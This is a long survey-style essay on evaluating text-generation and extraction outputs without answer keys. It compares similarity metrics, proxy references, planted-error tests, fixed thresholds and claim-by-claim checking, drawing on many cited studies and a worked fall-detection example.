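Different sets of sound references can produce different rankings of the same systems. *References Matter* (2025) used three collections in which several people had summarised each document. It drew one human summary per document at random, ranked the summarisation systems against those summaries, and repeated the draw 100 times. The BLEU and ROUGE rankings agreed only weakly to moderately across draws, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Metrics that rely on language models, such as BLEURT, gave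 steadier rankings.

When *References Matter* scored each human summary against the others for the same document, the average ROUGE-L was only 25 to 29 out of 100. Three master's students rated human and machine summaries without knowing which was which, and gave the machine summaries slightly higher marks on most qualities. For coherence, Claude 3.5 averaged 4.75 out of 5 and the human writers 4.54. Similarity to a human reference is a questionable measure of an output's quality when readers prefer the output.

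The same thing can happen in extraction. Suppose a tired annotator read the four sentences about fall detection and wrote down only the problem of falls in the shower. Output C, which also includes the problem of alerting neighbours, would lose marks for a correct answer. The source document contains both problems, so a comparison with the source could credit both.

According to Ito and colleagues, early studies usually found reference-free metrics less accurate than reference-based ones, but some recent studies found the reverse when references were few or poor.

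### The whole source as the reference

Donaway, Drummey and Mather proposed in 2000 that a summary's similarity to its source could indicate the summary's quality, but nobody checked the idea against human ratings at the time. Louis and Nenkova first tested it thoroughly in *Automatically Assessing Machine Summary Content Without a Gold Standard* (2013), using 53 systems from a 2009 competition, each of which summarised 44 sets of ten news articles in at most 100 words.

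The best measures of similarity came from information theory. A typical one is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in the two texts. Let *P* and *Q* be the shares of each word in the source and the summary, and let *M* be the average of the two:

$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

The divergence is 0 when both texts use words in the same proportions and 1 when they share no words. If half the words in a source were "fall" and half were "watch", and the summary contained only "fall", the divergence would be 0.31. Lower values are better, so a useful measure should correlate negatively with human ratings. *Query-Focused Opinion Summarization for User-Generated Content* (2016) cites a correlation of −0.737 from Louis and Nenkova's work.

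Louis and Nenkova's best result without human summaries was a correlation of 0.93 with human rankings of the systems. ROUGE, using four human summaries per set of articles, achieved correlations between 0.76 and 0.94. They nevertheless intended their measures to complement human references during development, when a team may need to test a system on documents that nobody has summarised.

Single summaries were much harder to score. *SUPERT* (Gao, Zhao and Eger, 2020) computed the same divergence on the 2009 data, but correlated the scores within each set of articles. The correlation had an absolute value of 0.386, compared with 0.692 for ROUGE-1 with human references. Comparing summaries with their source worked well enough to rank 53 systems over 44 sets of articles, but not to reliably identify the better of two summaries of the same articles.

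#### DocAsRef

Metrics with embeddings improved matters. Bao, Tu and colleagues (2022), in *DocAsRef*, took four existing reference-based metrics, including ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEURT, and put the source article in the place meant for the human summary. They changed nothing else in the basic test. They then correlated the scores of single summaries with human ratings from two collections of news summaries, SummEval and Newsroom. These are the rank correlations for BERTScore F1:

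| Collection and quality | Human summary as reference | Source as reference |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval, consistency | 0.088 | 0.308 |
| SummEval, relevance | 0.301 | 0.401 |
| Newsroom, informativeness | 0.149 | 0.689 |
| Newsroom, relevance | 0.171 | 0.617 |

Consistency here means faithfulness to the article, and relevance means including its main points. BERTScore improved on every quality that raters judged in either collection. On SummEval's relevance ratings, it did about twice as well as BLANC (0.197) and came close to judge models built on GPT-3.5 (about 0.39 to 0.44).

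The huge gains on Newsroom probably come more from bad references than from a good substitute. *Unsupervised Reference-Free Summary Quality Evaluation via Contrastive Learning* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reports that Newsroom's human references average 1.43 sentences, for articles of about 31 sentences. A summary can make several good points that such a short reference leaves out.

Newsroom is also an easy test. Its ratings cover only 420 summaries from seven systems of clearly different quality. With the article as the reference, ROUGE-1 recall correlated with informativeness almost as well as BERTScore recall did (0.744 versus 0.750). Since every summary of an article is scored against the same text, ROUGE-1 recall mostly counts how many of the article's words a summary contains. Both scores may therefore have done well partly because raters found longer summaries more informative.

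The SummEval results are less encouraging. A correlation of 0.401 is a real improvement on 0.301, but a metric with that correlation still ranks many individual summaries in the wrong order. ROUGE-1 recall's correlation with relevance fell to 0.128 when the source replaced the human summary, from either 0.250 or 0.309 (the paper prints both figures). Replacing the reference helped only when the metric could handle a long text full of details that a summary should omit.

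"Whole source" may also overstate how much of the article the metric used. The Newsroom articles that Wu and colleagues counted average 862 words, and BERTScore is limited to 510 tokens, so it probably compared many summaries with less than half of the article.

#### Later results

Later tests support using the source alongside a human reference more than using it instead of one. Gigant and colleagues built a metric that weights each n-gram in the source by importance and adds up the weights of those that appear in the summary. They compared how well this metric and ROUGE-1 ranked systems for relevance on three collections, with human references from news articles (SummEval), scientific papers and government reports.

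| Metric | News | Scientific papers | Government reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 with a human reference | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Weighted overlap with the source | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Both combined | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Judge model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The source worked better than the human reference only for news. Combining the two worked better than using either alone for news and scientific papers, but the human references alone did best for government reports.

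Another concern is that SummEval's rated summaries come from systems built between 2017 and 2019. *References Matter* collected ratings of summaries by newer language models in twelve genres, and found that standard metrics with human references had little or no correlation with those ratings. This suggests that correlations from the older systems may not hold for current ones, though it doesn't refute *DocAsRef*, because the test did not use the source as the reference.

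### Sentences selected from the source

A source contains much that a good output should leave out, so the next idea is to keep only its important sentences. SUPERT does this for summaries of several news articles on one subject:

1. Take the first 10 to 15 sentences of each article and treat them together as the reference.
2. Use a version of BERT to give every token in the reference and the summary an embedding.
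3. Find the cheapest way to turn one set of embeddings into the other, where moving a token costs more the further it has to go. The lower the total cost, the better the summary.

The articles averaged 24 sentences, so this reference keeps roughly half of each one. The choice of sentences made a large difference to how well the scores tracked human ratings of single summaries. These are the rank correlations on the 2009 competition data:

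| Reference text | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 15 random sentences per article | 0.258 |
| Sentences that resemble many others in the article | 0.423 |
| All sentences | 0.435 |
| First 15 sentences per article | 0.459 |
| Human summaries, scored with a similar metric | 0.701 |

The gain over the full text is small, and it depends on journalists putting the main news first. Gao and colleagues conclude that, without information about position, it might be better to use every sentence. Even for news, nearly every metric got worse when Bao and colleagues compared summaries with only the opening of each article, and shorter openings did more harm. They tested summaries of single articles, whereas SUPERT had ten articles per subject. The openings of ten reports on one event may together cover most of what matters even if no single opening does.

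An evaluator who extracts clauses from contracts or research challenges from papers has no comparable rule. Research challenges can appear in the introduction, the discussion or a remark about a failed experiment.

#### Closest-sentence matching

Closest-sentence matching, which Oppenlaender and Hämäläinen used for their research challenges, also selects its reference from the source. The selection depends on the output being evaluated, whereas SUPERT uses the same reference for every system.

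Bao and colleagues tested a similar approach, a variant of BERTScore that matches each summary sentence with the most similar sentence in the article and averages the cosine similarities. On SummEval, its scores correlated at 0.378 with consistency and 0.169 with relevance, compared with 0.308 and 0.401 for ordinary BERTScore F1 computed against the source. Sentence matching was thus somewhat better at detecting unsupported statements but much worse at detecting whether a summary had picked the right content, which is very important when evaluating extraction.

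Even where correlation with human ratings rises, researchers disagree about what the rise means. Gigant and colleagues describe work by Oleg Vasilyev and John Bohannon, two of BLANC's designers, who chose source sentences to maximise each summary's score and found that agreement with human raters rose. Vasilyev and Bohannon called this a "false" improvement, because the procedure may imitate raters' shortcut of looking only at the parts of a document that resemble the summary. Another group also saw agreement rise after selecting parts of the document, but attributed this to the shorter text being easier for a judge model to use. Gigant and colleagues think the meaning depends on how the evaluator picks the sentences. They consider a document's main points a reasonable standard, but say that passages chosen because they resemble the output may only reproduce the raters' shortcut.

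### Answers from another model

A second model can write the reference. Louis and Nenkova tried two early versions of this. First, they added the best-scoring machine summaries to a single human summary, and the scores came closer to human judgment than with the human summary alone. Then they scored each system against all the other systems' summaries of the same articles, and the resulting ranking correlated with the human ranking at above 0.9. This second method rewards agreement with the majority, so it works only if most systems select content reasonably well.

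Ito and colleagues note that the quality of proxy references strongly affects the evaluation. The method needs a capable model to grade other models, which Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) object to. But the survey cites evidence from translation that a model can correctly rank models that are better than itself on average.

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tested model-written references on a much wider range of tasks. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two answers to their question and vote for the better one. The test worked as follows:

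1. Other language models answer the same prompt, and their answers become the references.
2. BLEU scores both of the original answers against these references.
3. The answer with the higher score wins, and the evaluator checks whether the user voted for it.

| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from a very small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 60.9% |
| Always prefer the longer answer | 65.1% |
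| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Smaller reward model | 76.7% |
| Larger reward model | 77.6% |

A reward model is a language model trained on human preferences to score answers. The paper reports 75.6% for the larger reward model in its introduction but 77.6% in its detailed results. BLEU came close to both figures. With 889 prompts, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points.

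One example shows how such a crude metric can succeed. A user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and English. The better answer scored 0.18 and the worse one 0.10, partly because the better answer shared the language headings and the number 6.1 with the reference. When strong models write the references, the words an answer shares with the references often include the facts and format the user asked for.

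The method also has weaknesses. A poor reference was worse than none, since using the smallest model's answers as references worked less well than preferring longer answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, and Chang and colleagues suspect that the unmatched n-grams outweighed the useful ones. Across reference models, agreement with users fell as the difference in length grew (a correlation of −0.78). BLEU did poorly on mathematics, probably because people can write the same result in many ways.

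Chang and colleagues then trained three small models with BLEU as the reward. This raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's average score on four benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6, while training with a reward model raised it to 45.9. Two of the paper's co-authors compared answers from the two trained versions without knowing which was which and found them about equally good.

For extraction, the most important feature of these references is that the models that wrote them were given the prompt. The score can therefore depend on what the prompt asks for, provided that the model writing the reference follows the instruction well.

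### An imperfect human text

Sometimes the only human-written text available is relevant but isn't an answer key. For example, two peer reviewers of a research paper may notice different faults, and neither review is the correct one. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) proposes a metric for such cases, GEM, which estimates how much information an output shares with the human text without assuming that the text is right.

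The idea is that a good review should make another good review of the same paper easier to predict. If *x* is the output and *y* the human text, the score is:

$$\text{GEM}(x, y) = \log \Pr(y \mid x) - \log \Pr(y)$$

The evaluator computes it in four steps:

1. Have a language model rewrite and summarise both texts in a uniform style, so that a shared manner of writing earns nothing.
2. Have a second language model compute the probability of the human text, token by token, without the output.
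3. Compute the probability again with the output in the prompt.
4. Subtract the logarithms, and average the result over all tasks.

Suppose the human review contains the word "underpowered". If the model gives it a probability of 0.01 without the output in the prompt and 0.20 with it, that word adds log(20), or about 3.0, to the score. A stricter version, GEM-S, includes the paper's abstract in the prompt both times, so an output gets little credit for repeating the abstract.

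Xu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, better systems get higher scores even though the human-written reference is imperfect. They call one system more informative than another if someone could produce the second system's outputs by adding noise to the first's. Adding noise cannot increase what an output reveals about the reference, so with enough tasks the more informative system must score at least as high, apart from a small error that depends on how well the language model estimates the probabilities. The proof assumes that output and reference are independent once the task is fixed, which rules out either one influencing the other.

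In a test with real reviews, students had written about 180 reviews of 30 project proposals, and an instructor had graded each review A, B or C. Each metric scored every review against the other reviews of the same proposal:

| Metric | Rank correlation with the instructor's grades |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | −0.061 |
| BLEU | 0.023 |
| GEM | 0.431 |
| GEM-S | 0.479 |
| Judge model (GPT-4o) | 0.537 |

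All the reference-based metrics used the same imperfect reviews, but BLEU and BERTScore extracted no useful information from them. An imperfect reference therefore works only with some ways of comparing texts.

The judge model did best on this test but was easier to fool than either version of GEM. Xu and colleagues took human reviews of 300 conference papers and replaced one review of each paper with a fictitious one that Claude had written from the abstract alone. The judge model's scores rose by 0.72 standard deviations, while GEM's fell by 0.19 and GEM-S's by 0.57. When they instead deleted every second sentence of the real reviews, the judge model's scores changed more than GEM's or GEM-S's.

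GEM still needs human-written text. Xu and colleagues warn that if every reviewer submitted text from GPT-4o, the metric might give GPT-4o the highest score. In Oppenlaender and Hämäläinen's study, the annotator's lists for 45 papers could serve as imperfect references, but the other 834 papers have nothing comparable.

### From summaries to extracted items

In all of these experiments, people judged whole summaries, chat answers or reviews rather than single extracted items. Extraction is closer to these settings if an evaluator joins everything a system extracted from a document into one text, which then resembles a short summary. The choice of proxy still matters a great deal, as the fall-detection example shows.

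The next table gives ROUGE-1 F1 for the four outputs against two references. The first column of scores uses the whole 40-word source. The second uses a list invented for this example to represent another model's reply to the same request: "Detecting falls in the shower; alerting neighbours without revealing the wearer's address."

| Output | Against the whole source | Against the other model's list |
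|---|---|---|
| A. One real problem, copied | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| B. A copied sentence that is not a problem | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| C. Both problems, in new words | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| D. An invented problem | 0.35 | 0.09 |

When the answers are scored against the source, C, the only complete one, comes last, and B, which is invented, comes second. A beats B only because A is longer, and a system that returned the whole document would score a perfect 1. Gigant and colleagues had the same problem with summaries and had to add a length penalty. When the answers are scored against the other model's list instead, B falls to zero and C overtakes D. A still comes first because ROUGE cannot match "tumbles" with "falls", but an embedding metric might correct that.

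The case for proxy references in extraction is therefore strongest for model-written ones. They resemble the outputs in length and form, they reflect the request, and every system is compared with the same one. The case is weakest for closest-sentence matching, because most of the favourable evidence comes from studies that fixed the comparison text in advance, so that its faults affected all systems. When the reference is instead chosen to match each output, an off-topic output can be scored against an off-topic sentence, and that fault may affect only one system. The proof for GEM doesn't apply either, because the output has influenced the reference.

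An evaluator can test a proxy if experts have annotated even a few dozen documents, as in Oppenlaender and Hämäläinen's study. The evaluator ranks several systems on those documents twice, once with the human lists and once with the proxy. If the rankings agree, that is modest but direct evidence that the proxy works for that task.

Such a check matters because a proxy's omissions do not show in the score. Suppose the other model had left out the neighbours and written only "Detecting falls in the shower". A's score would rise from 0.26 to 0.38, and C's would fall from 0.21 to 0.10, even though C would still be the only complete answer.

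## The case against grading by similarity

Critics object to treating a high similarity score as success, because a system can get one without doing the task well and because some serious errors barely lower it. They mostly accept that the scores correlate with human ratings.

### Reference-free metrics as generators

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that reference-free metrics should not measure progress on a task, even where no references exist. They start from how a translation or summarisation system works. The system has a model *θ* that scores any possible output *y* for an input *x*, and a search procedure that looks for the output with the highest score:

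$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\ \theta(x, y)$$

The argument then has four steps:

1. A reference-free metric also takes only *x* and *y* and returns a score. It is the same kind of function as *θ*, so anyone who adds a search procedure has a translator or summariser. A reference-based metric also needs a human text, which the system doesn't have when it writes.
2. Some output must get the metric's highest score. A system that always found this output would count as perfect, whatever readers thought of it.
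3. Other systems score higher the more their outputs resemble this one.
4. If a system writes something better than the metric's top output, the improvement can count against it.

The metric Prism-src is a translation model that scores a translation by the average log-probability it gives it. The German word "Kater" means both "tomcat" and "hangover". For a sentence about a man with a hangover, the top translation that Deutsch and colleagues found with Prism-src was that he "has only one powerful cat". It scored −0.4, higher than the correct human translation, which scored −1.6.

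By this definition, closest-sentence matching is also reference-free, even when the final comparison uses BLEU, because the proxy reference, and therefore the score, depends only on the source and the output. The highest-scoring output is easy to find, since any sentence copied from the source matches itself perfectly.

#### Tests on translation and summarisation

Deutsch and colleagues tested Prism-src and two other metrics. COMET-QE is a model trained to predict human ratings of translations without a reference. QuestEval generates questions from the document and the summary, then checks whether each text contains the answers to questions generated from the other. The translations came from WMT'19, the 2019 machine translation conference, with 10 to 20 systems in each of 18 language pairs. The summaries came from SummEval and REALSumm, which cover 16 and 25 systems, respectively, on the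 same news collection.

For each metric, they searched for high-scoring outputs as they generated text, without any human reference. For Prism-src, they generated translations with the metric's own translation model. For COMET-QE, they reranked candidate translations from an existing system, keeping the one with the highest score. For QuestEval, they built each summary by repeatedly adding the article sentence that raised the score most.

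The searches produced the highest scores in every language pair and in both summary collections. For German to English, the best WMT'19 system scored 0.347 on COMET-QE, and reranking reached 0.478. But when Deutsch and colleagues scored the same outputs with reference-based metrics, many were average or worse. The summaries optimized for QuestEval had some of the lowest ROUGE-2 scores in REALSumm.

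No one rated these outputs by hand, so the evidence that they were poor comes largely from other similarity scores. The experiment provides stronger evidence that a developer can easily raise a reference-free score. The same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever someone tries twenty prompts for an extraction task and keeps the one that scores best.

Human references often scored below system outputs. From German to English, only one system had a lower Prism-src score than the human translations, and nearly every summariser beat the human summaries on QuestEval. The problem was smaller with COMET-QE, perhaps because its training data included ratings of human translations. Deutsch and colleagues call the pattern a bias because they think the human texts are very likely better. That assumption is weaker now, so a low score for a human text may sometimes be correct. The subtitle of *REBEAL*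 (2026), a study of translation metrics, begins "Human References Are No Longer the Best Translation", and the readers in *References Matter* slightly preferred machine summaries.

In their last experiment, Deutsch and colleagues used each reference-free metric's top output as a proxy reference and scored every system against it with an ordinary reference-based metric. Across systems, these scores had average correlations of 0.95 with Prism-src, 0.92 with COMET-QE and 0.88 with QuestEval. Using a reference-free metric was therefore roughly equivalent to comparing each system with one model's answer. Some other reference-based metrics gave weaker correlations.

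A high correlation doesn't prove that the rankings were wrong, since a good system may resemble a good proxy because both are good. Agrawal and colleagues studied Prism-src in 2021 and found no sign that it ranked systems too high for resembling its own output. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists, and that the earlier study only failed to find harm to the rankings. So Deutsch and colleagues have shown that developers can exploit these metrics, but not that the metrics misrank systems that nobody tuned to them.

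### Tests with planted errors

Correlations do not show which errors a metric misses. Researchers can find out by adding an error to a good text and checking whether the score falls.

*A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021), an early study, used real translation errors in a similar way. Each German sentence came with a faulty English machine translation, a version of it that a person had corrected, and a correct translation that a translator had written independently. BERTScore passed if it rated the two correct translations as more similar to each other than the faulty one was to the reference.

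With the independent translation as the reference, BERTScore passed at least 97% of the time for every type of error. With the corrected machine translation as the reference, it passed 73% of the time for untranslated words and 44% to 50% of the time for every other type, about what guessing would achieve. BLEU did worse throughout, passing less than 50% of the time with the independent translation and less than 13% with the corrected machine translation. Using the corrected machine translation resembles closest-sentence matching, in which the evaluator deliberately picks a reference that looks like the output.

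*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested a wider range of planted errors, including negations, switched names and missing words. Most of them lowered most scores, and BLEU passed every translation test. BERTScore and ROUGE failed mainly on omissions. When the researchers cut off the ends of news summaries, BERTScore's F1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L did not fall steadily. BERTScore's precision rose as the summaries got shorter, which made up for the loss of recall. The researchers suspect that summaries of the same article agree most in their opening words. The same cuts lowered every metric's score on single-sentence translations, where the output and the reference were nearly identical to begin with.

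BERTScore's recall had the opposite weakness. A copy of the whole article scored 0.332, compared with 0.266 for the human summary. Precision fell so far that F1 dropped from 0.223 to 0.065. He et al. advise evaluators to report all three figures or to give recall more weight. The extra weight helps detect omissions but would reduce the penalty for padding.

#### How far the scores fall

A metric could pass these tests if its score fell by a tiny amount. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, measured the size of the fall for 373 sentences from two Quebec statutes. Each sentence had one small edit that changed its legal effect, such as "must" to "may", "before" to "after", or an amount multiplied by ten. If *s* is the original sentence, *s′* the edited one and *u* an unrelated sentence from the statutes, the margin of a metric *m* is:

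$$\text{margin} = \frac{m(s,s) - m(s,s')}{m(s,s) - m(s,u)}$$

A margin of 0 means the metric scores an edited sentence the same as an identical one, and a margin of 1 means it scores the edited sentence the same as an unrelated one. One French version of BERTScore averaged 1.000 for identical sentences, 0.982 for edited ones and 0.193 for unrelated ones. Its margin was therefore (1.000 − 0.982)/(1.000 − 0.193), or about 0.022.

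Seven versions of BERTScore and sentence embeddings had margins from 0.022 to 0.039. All seven scored the identical sentence above the edited one every time, so they would have passed a test that only checked whether the score fell. A count of shared words had a margin of 0.079. An entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another, had a margin of 0.670, and a judge model had one of 0.370. Baral cautions that entailment models are trained on many such contrasts, so they may recognise the form of the edits rather than their legal effect. No lawyers confirmed that each edit changed the law, although this is hard to doubt for the edits involving "must" and "may".

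Other recent studies address narrower problems. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) changed numbers in financial sentences, and *SITAR* (2026) deleted "not" from speech transcripts. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested the embeddings that some software uses to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. The n-gram scores in the last column of the table are worked examples.

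| Planted error | BERTScore | Sentence embeddings | N-gram scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed meaning | 0.987 and 0.967 for two sentences that each lost a "not" (*SITAR*) | 0.961 when "withhold the study drug" became "administer the study drug" (Frias) | BLEU of 0.79 when "Nobody yet knows how to detect a fall in the shower" becomes "Everybody already knows how…" |
| Changed number | 0.97 for a 2% and a 20% revenue increase (Huang and colleagues) | Usually higher than for faithful rewrites, in one deployed system (Frias) | BLEU of 0.49 when "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" becomes 20%, and also when it becomes "2.0%" |
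| Swapped names or roles | Higher, on average, after someone swapped names in the reference (*REBEAL*) | A margin of 0.035, averaged over 13 metrics of several kinds (Baral) | ROUGE-1 of 1.00 for "the insured must pay the insurer" against "the insurer must pay the insured" |

BLEU falls sharply for the changed number because the sentence is short and the number is in the middle, where changing it breaks most of the longer runs of words. But harmlessly rewriting the number as "2.0%" lowers the score just as much, so a drop in an n-gram score may not distinguish an error from a change of format.

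BERTScore has a different problem with numbers. Huang and colleagues found that it rated "Revenue increased by 4%" as closer to "40%" (0.976) than to "3.56%" (0.964), probably because the software splits 3.56 into separate pieces while 4 and 40 look alike. Among versions of the same sentence, BERTScore rated the nearest number above the farthest in 92% of cases with random changes and 83% with rule-based changes, such as adding a digit. Across different sentences, its accuracy with rule-based changes was 48%. This last test is very strict because it orders pairs by the absolute size of the change, even though a one-dollar change matters more for a two-dollar share than a five-dollar change does for a thousand-dollar one.

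*REBEAL* planted errors in the reference instead of the output, which is relevant to proxies written by another model. A sound metric should give a good translation a lower score when the reference is damaged. Across seven kinds of damage, BERTScore nearly always did so except when names were swapped, where it failed to lower the score in 95% of cases. Two metrics trained on human ratings failed in about a quarter of cases. If a proxy names the wrong company or drug, a similarity score may not reveal the error.

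#### A bias in the tests themselves

Planted errors usually change one or two words, while a faithful rewording can change nearly all of them. In Frias's naturally written examples, word overlap with the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.72 for the reversals and 0.06 for the faithful rewordings. On these examples, most of the embedding set-ups gave every reversal a higher similarity score than every faithful rewording.

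Results improved when Frias chose pairs with equal word overlap. In the two best set-ups, a faithful rewording scored above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Embeddings therefore contain some information about negation, but differences in wording usually hide it. Each condition had only ten pairs, and someone using the metric cannot choose outputs with equal overlap. In ordinary use, the errors that matter will often have high overlap and the good paraphrases low overlap.

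Better embeddings may reduce the problem. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) retrains an embedding model on sets of sentences that include negated and hedged versions. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) notes the same problem with negation and adds a judge model to compare extracted claims with reference claims.

### What researchers report

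Reiter's 2018 review of BLEU reported widely varying correlations but still found enough evidence to use the metric for its original purpose, as a diagnostic for machine translation systems. The evidence did not support using BLEU for other kinds of text generation, for single texts, or as the main test of a scientific hypothesis. Extraction falls outside the supported use because it is not machine translation, and checking individual extracted items also involves scoring single texts.

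Researchers still use such scores widely. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to collect evaluation details from 14,171 papers at four conferences between 2020 and 2025, then analysed 3,334 papers on text generation. About 95% used automatic metrics, and 81.5% of the translation papers reported BLEU. Yang and colleagues call this "metric inertia" and blame it partly on older datasets that supply a single reference, which makes overlap easy to compute.

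They also asked whether papers explain what a metric is meant to measure. Two annotators read 50 papers with 183 mentions of metrics and found that only 21% to 36% of the mentions named a quality such as fluency or factual accuracy. Only 6% of the papers named one for every metric. The annotators agreed only moderately, so the exact share is uncertain, but even by the higher estimate, most mentions didn't name a quality. The analysis excluded tasks whose outputs can be checked for exact correctness, so it probably covers few extraction papers.

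Yang and colleagues still accept similarity scores when a reference exists, but they recommend BERTScore or BLEURT over n-gram metrics. They also ask researchers to name the quality that each metric measures.

Their own study was a large extraction task without an answer key, and they checked it by hand. Eleven researchers annotated 110 papers for comparison with the models' answers. In a separate check of 90 papers, people found an average of 13.86 results per paper that compared judge models with human ratings, while the language model had found 4.31. The model missed results mainly because the conversion from PDF had lost most of the tables. Even if the text of every extracted result had matched the source perfectly, that would not have revealed the missing results.

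### Fixed thresholds

A score is easier to report when a threshold defines what counts as good. *Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability* (Khan and Filkov, 2026) extracts practical recommendations for open-source software projects from 829 research papers. To choose a model, it compares four models and three prompt styles on ten papers, for which two researchers had written down 42 recommendations. It scores the outputs with BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR and BERTScore.

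Khan and Filkov call these scores "only a weak proxy" for quality, because a valid recommendation can be worded in many ways and their key has only one wording of each. They say they used the scores only to choose between set-ups, and that their main evidence of quality is a manual check of 100 extracted recommendations. Yet they cite cut-offs that recent studies treat as signs of "very good performance": 0.4 for BLEU and ROUGE-L, 0.5 for METEOR and 0.6 for BERTScore. Their best set-up had a BLEU score of 0.66.

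The earlier examples show how badly such cut-offs can work. The seven-word phrase about power dynamics is copied exactly from its source but fails the BLEU and METEOR cut-offs. Output D, which invents a problem of falls on the stairs, passes both, and its ROUGE-L of 0.82 is twice the cut-off. The meaning of a BERTScore cut-off of 0.6 depends on the model used to compute the score. With the default English model, even random pairs of sentences would pass, but Khan and Filkov used an older model with a different scale.

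Software developers build similar cut-offs into products. LlamaIndex, a library for building language-model applications, has an evaluator that by default accepts an answer as correct if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the reference's is at least 0.8. In Frias's tests with nine embedding set-ups, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers. Frias also tested a guard in a working system that was meant to block rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning. Its cut-off was 0.60, and it passed all 15 faithful rewrites and all 56 harmful ones, which scored at least 0.83.

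A different cut-off would not have made the guard accurate. Even when Frias chose one using the test data, the average of the guard's accuracy on harmful rewrites and its accuracy on faithful ones stayed below 58%. The scores of the two kinds of rewrite overlapped, so no single cut-off could separate them.

### The defenders' replies

Khan and Filkov's stated use is comparing set-ups on the same documents, which needs no cut-off. As in the case for proxies, an error that affects all systems equally cancels out. Errors like the planted ones weaken this reply only if some systems make more of them than others, or if the metric penalises something harmless more heavily than these errors.

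Harmless differences in wording may lower a similarity score more than errors do. In Baral's tests, an edit that changed the law lowered BERTScore by 0.018, so a system that copied every clause but reversed the meaning of one in ten would lose only about 0.002 on average. In Hanna and Bojar's collection of corrected machine translations, two correct versions of the same sentence averaged 0.587. The languages and scales differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the gap is very large. A system that rewords everything correctly could easily score below one that copies and sometimes reverses the meaning. Even between systems that copy to the same extent, small real differences may be hard to detect.

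Another reply is to use several references, so that a correct answer is more likely to match one of them, which should reduce the penalty for paraphrase. Deutsch and colleagues likewise recommend spending money on human references rather than on new reference-free metrics. Their main objection to those metrics doesn't apply to references that people wrote independently of the systems being evaluated.

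Extra references also give wrong answers more chances to match. *RECOM* (2026) scored models' answers to 11,528 Reddit posts against real references and against random ones. For one model, Mistral, ROUGE-1 averaged 0.083 across the real references and 0.053 across the random ones. Taking only the best match raised these figures to 0.23 and 0.16. The gap grew, so the extra references helped, but the score for unrelated text tripled. Readers can't interpret the 0.23 without the random score. More references do little about reversals, since a reversed sentence remains close to the reference it reverses.

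The last reply is to keep the scores as diagnostics, as many critics already recommend. Deutsch and colleagues accept reference-free measures for qualities such as faithfulness, as long as researchers report them as descriptions and don't try to maximise them. In extraction, ROUGE precision against the source would measure how much a model copies, and a sudden change after a new prompt would be a reason to look at the outputs. None of the objections apply to these uses, because the evaluator doesn't have to assume that a higher score is better.

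Baral suggests using metrics to decide which legal clauses a person should review first. This would save time if poor outputs scored low, but some extraction errors score high. With the fall-detection outputs, a reviewer who started with the output least similar to the source would read the only complete answer first and might never reach the two wrong ones.

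## The case for checking each extracted item

A reader can see what is wrong with the outputs about fall detection by checking whether the source supports each item and whether the item is an unsolved problem, without using a similarity score. Advocates of item-level checking want evaluation to work this way, usually with a judge model in place of the human reader.

### The procedure

The full procedure has five steps:

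1. Split each output into single claims, so that one verdict can apply to each.
2. Find the passages in the source that bear on the claim.
3. Decide whether those passages support it.
4. Decide whether the claim is the kind of item that the request asked for.
5. Combine the verdicts, for example as the share of claims that pass both tests.

If *s*ᵢ is 1 when the source supports claim *i* and 0 when it doesn't, and *v*ᵢ records task validity in the same way, the combined score for *n* claims is:

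$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\, v_i$$

In the fall-detection example, the first step splits output C into two claims, one about the shower and one about alerting neighbours, and both pass. A's only claim also passes, while B fails on task validity and D on support. A and C therefore score 1, and B and D score 0. Wording no longer affects the score, so C is not penalised for paraphrasing, and D gets no credit for its near-copy. A ties with C despite missing an item because the procedure checks only what a model returned. Detecting the missing item requires a different kind of test.

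The second and third steps can sometimes be done without a judge model. *TextMineX* extracts *triples*, each with a subject, a relation and an object, from reports on landmine clearance. To check for hallucinations, software first standardizes word endings and punctuation. It then flags a triple if the subject or object does not occur in the report, or if the relation is not on an approved list. This catches invented names with little computation, but it would pass a triple that links two real names by a wrong but approved relation, and fail one that correctly paraphrases a name.

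### GenRES

*GENRES* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposed five scores for triples that language models extract. A model might extract the triple (Alice, live in, Champaign) from "Alice lives in Champaign". In *closed* extraction, the prompt supplies the two names and a fixed list of relations to choose from. In *open* extraction, the prompt asks for as many relations as possible, in any words, so exact matching with an answer key is almost hopeless.

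GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct extracted triples from 500 samples of NYT10m, a collection of New York Times text, and 200 samples of CDR, a collection of medical abstracts about chemicals and diseases. The same model then judged whether the text supported each triple.

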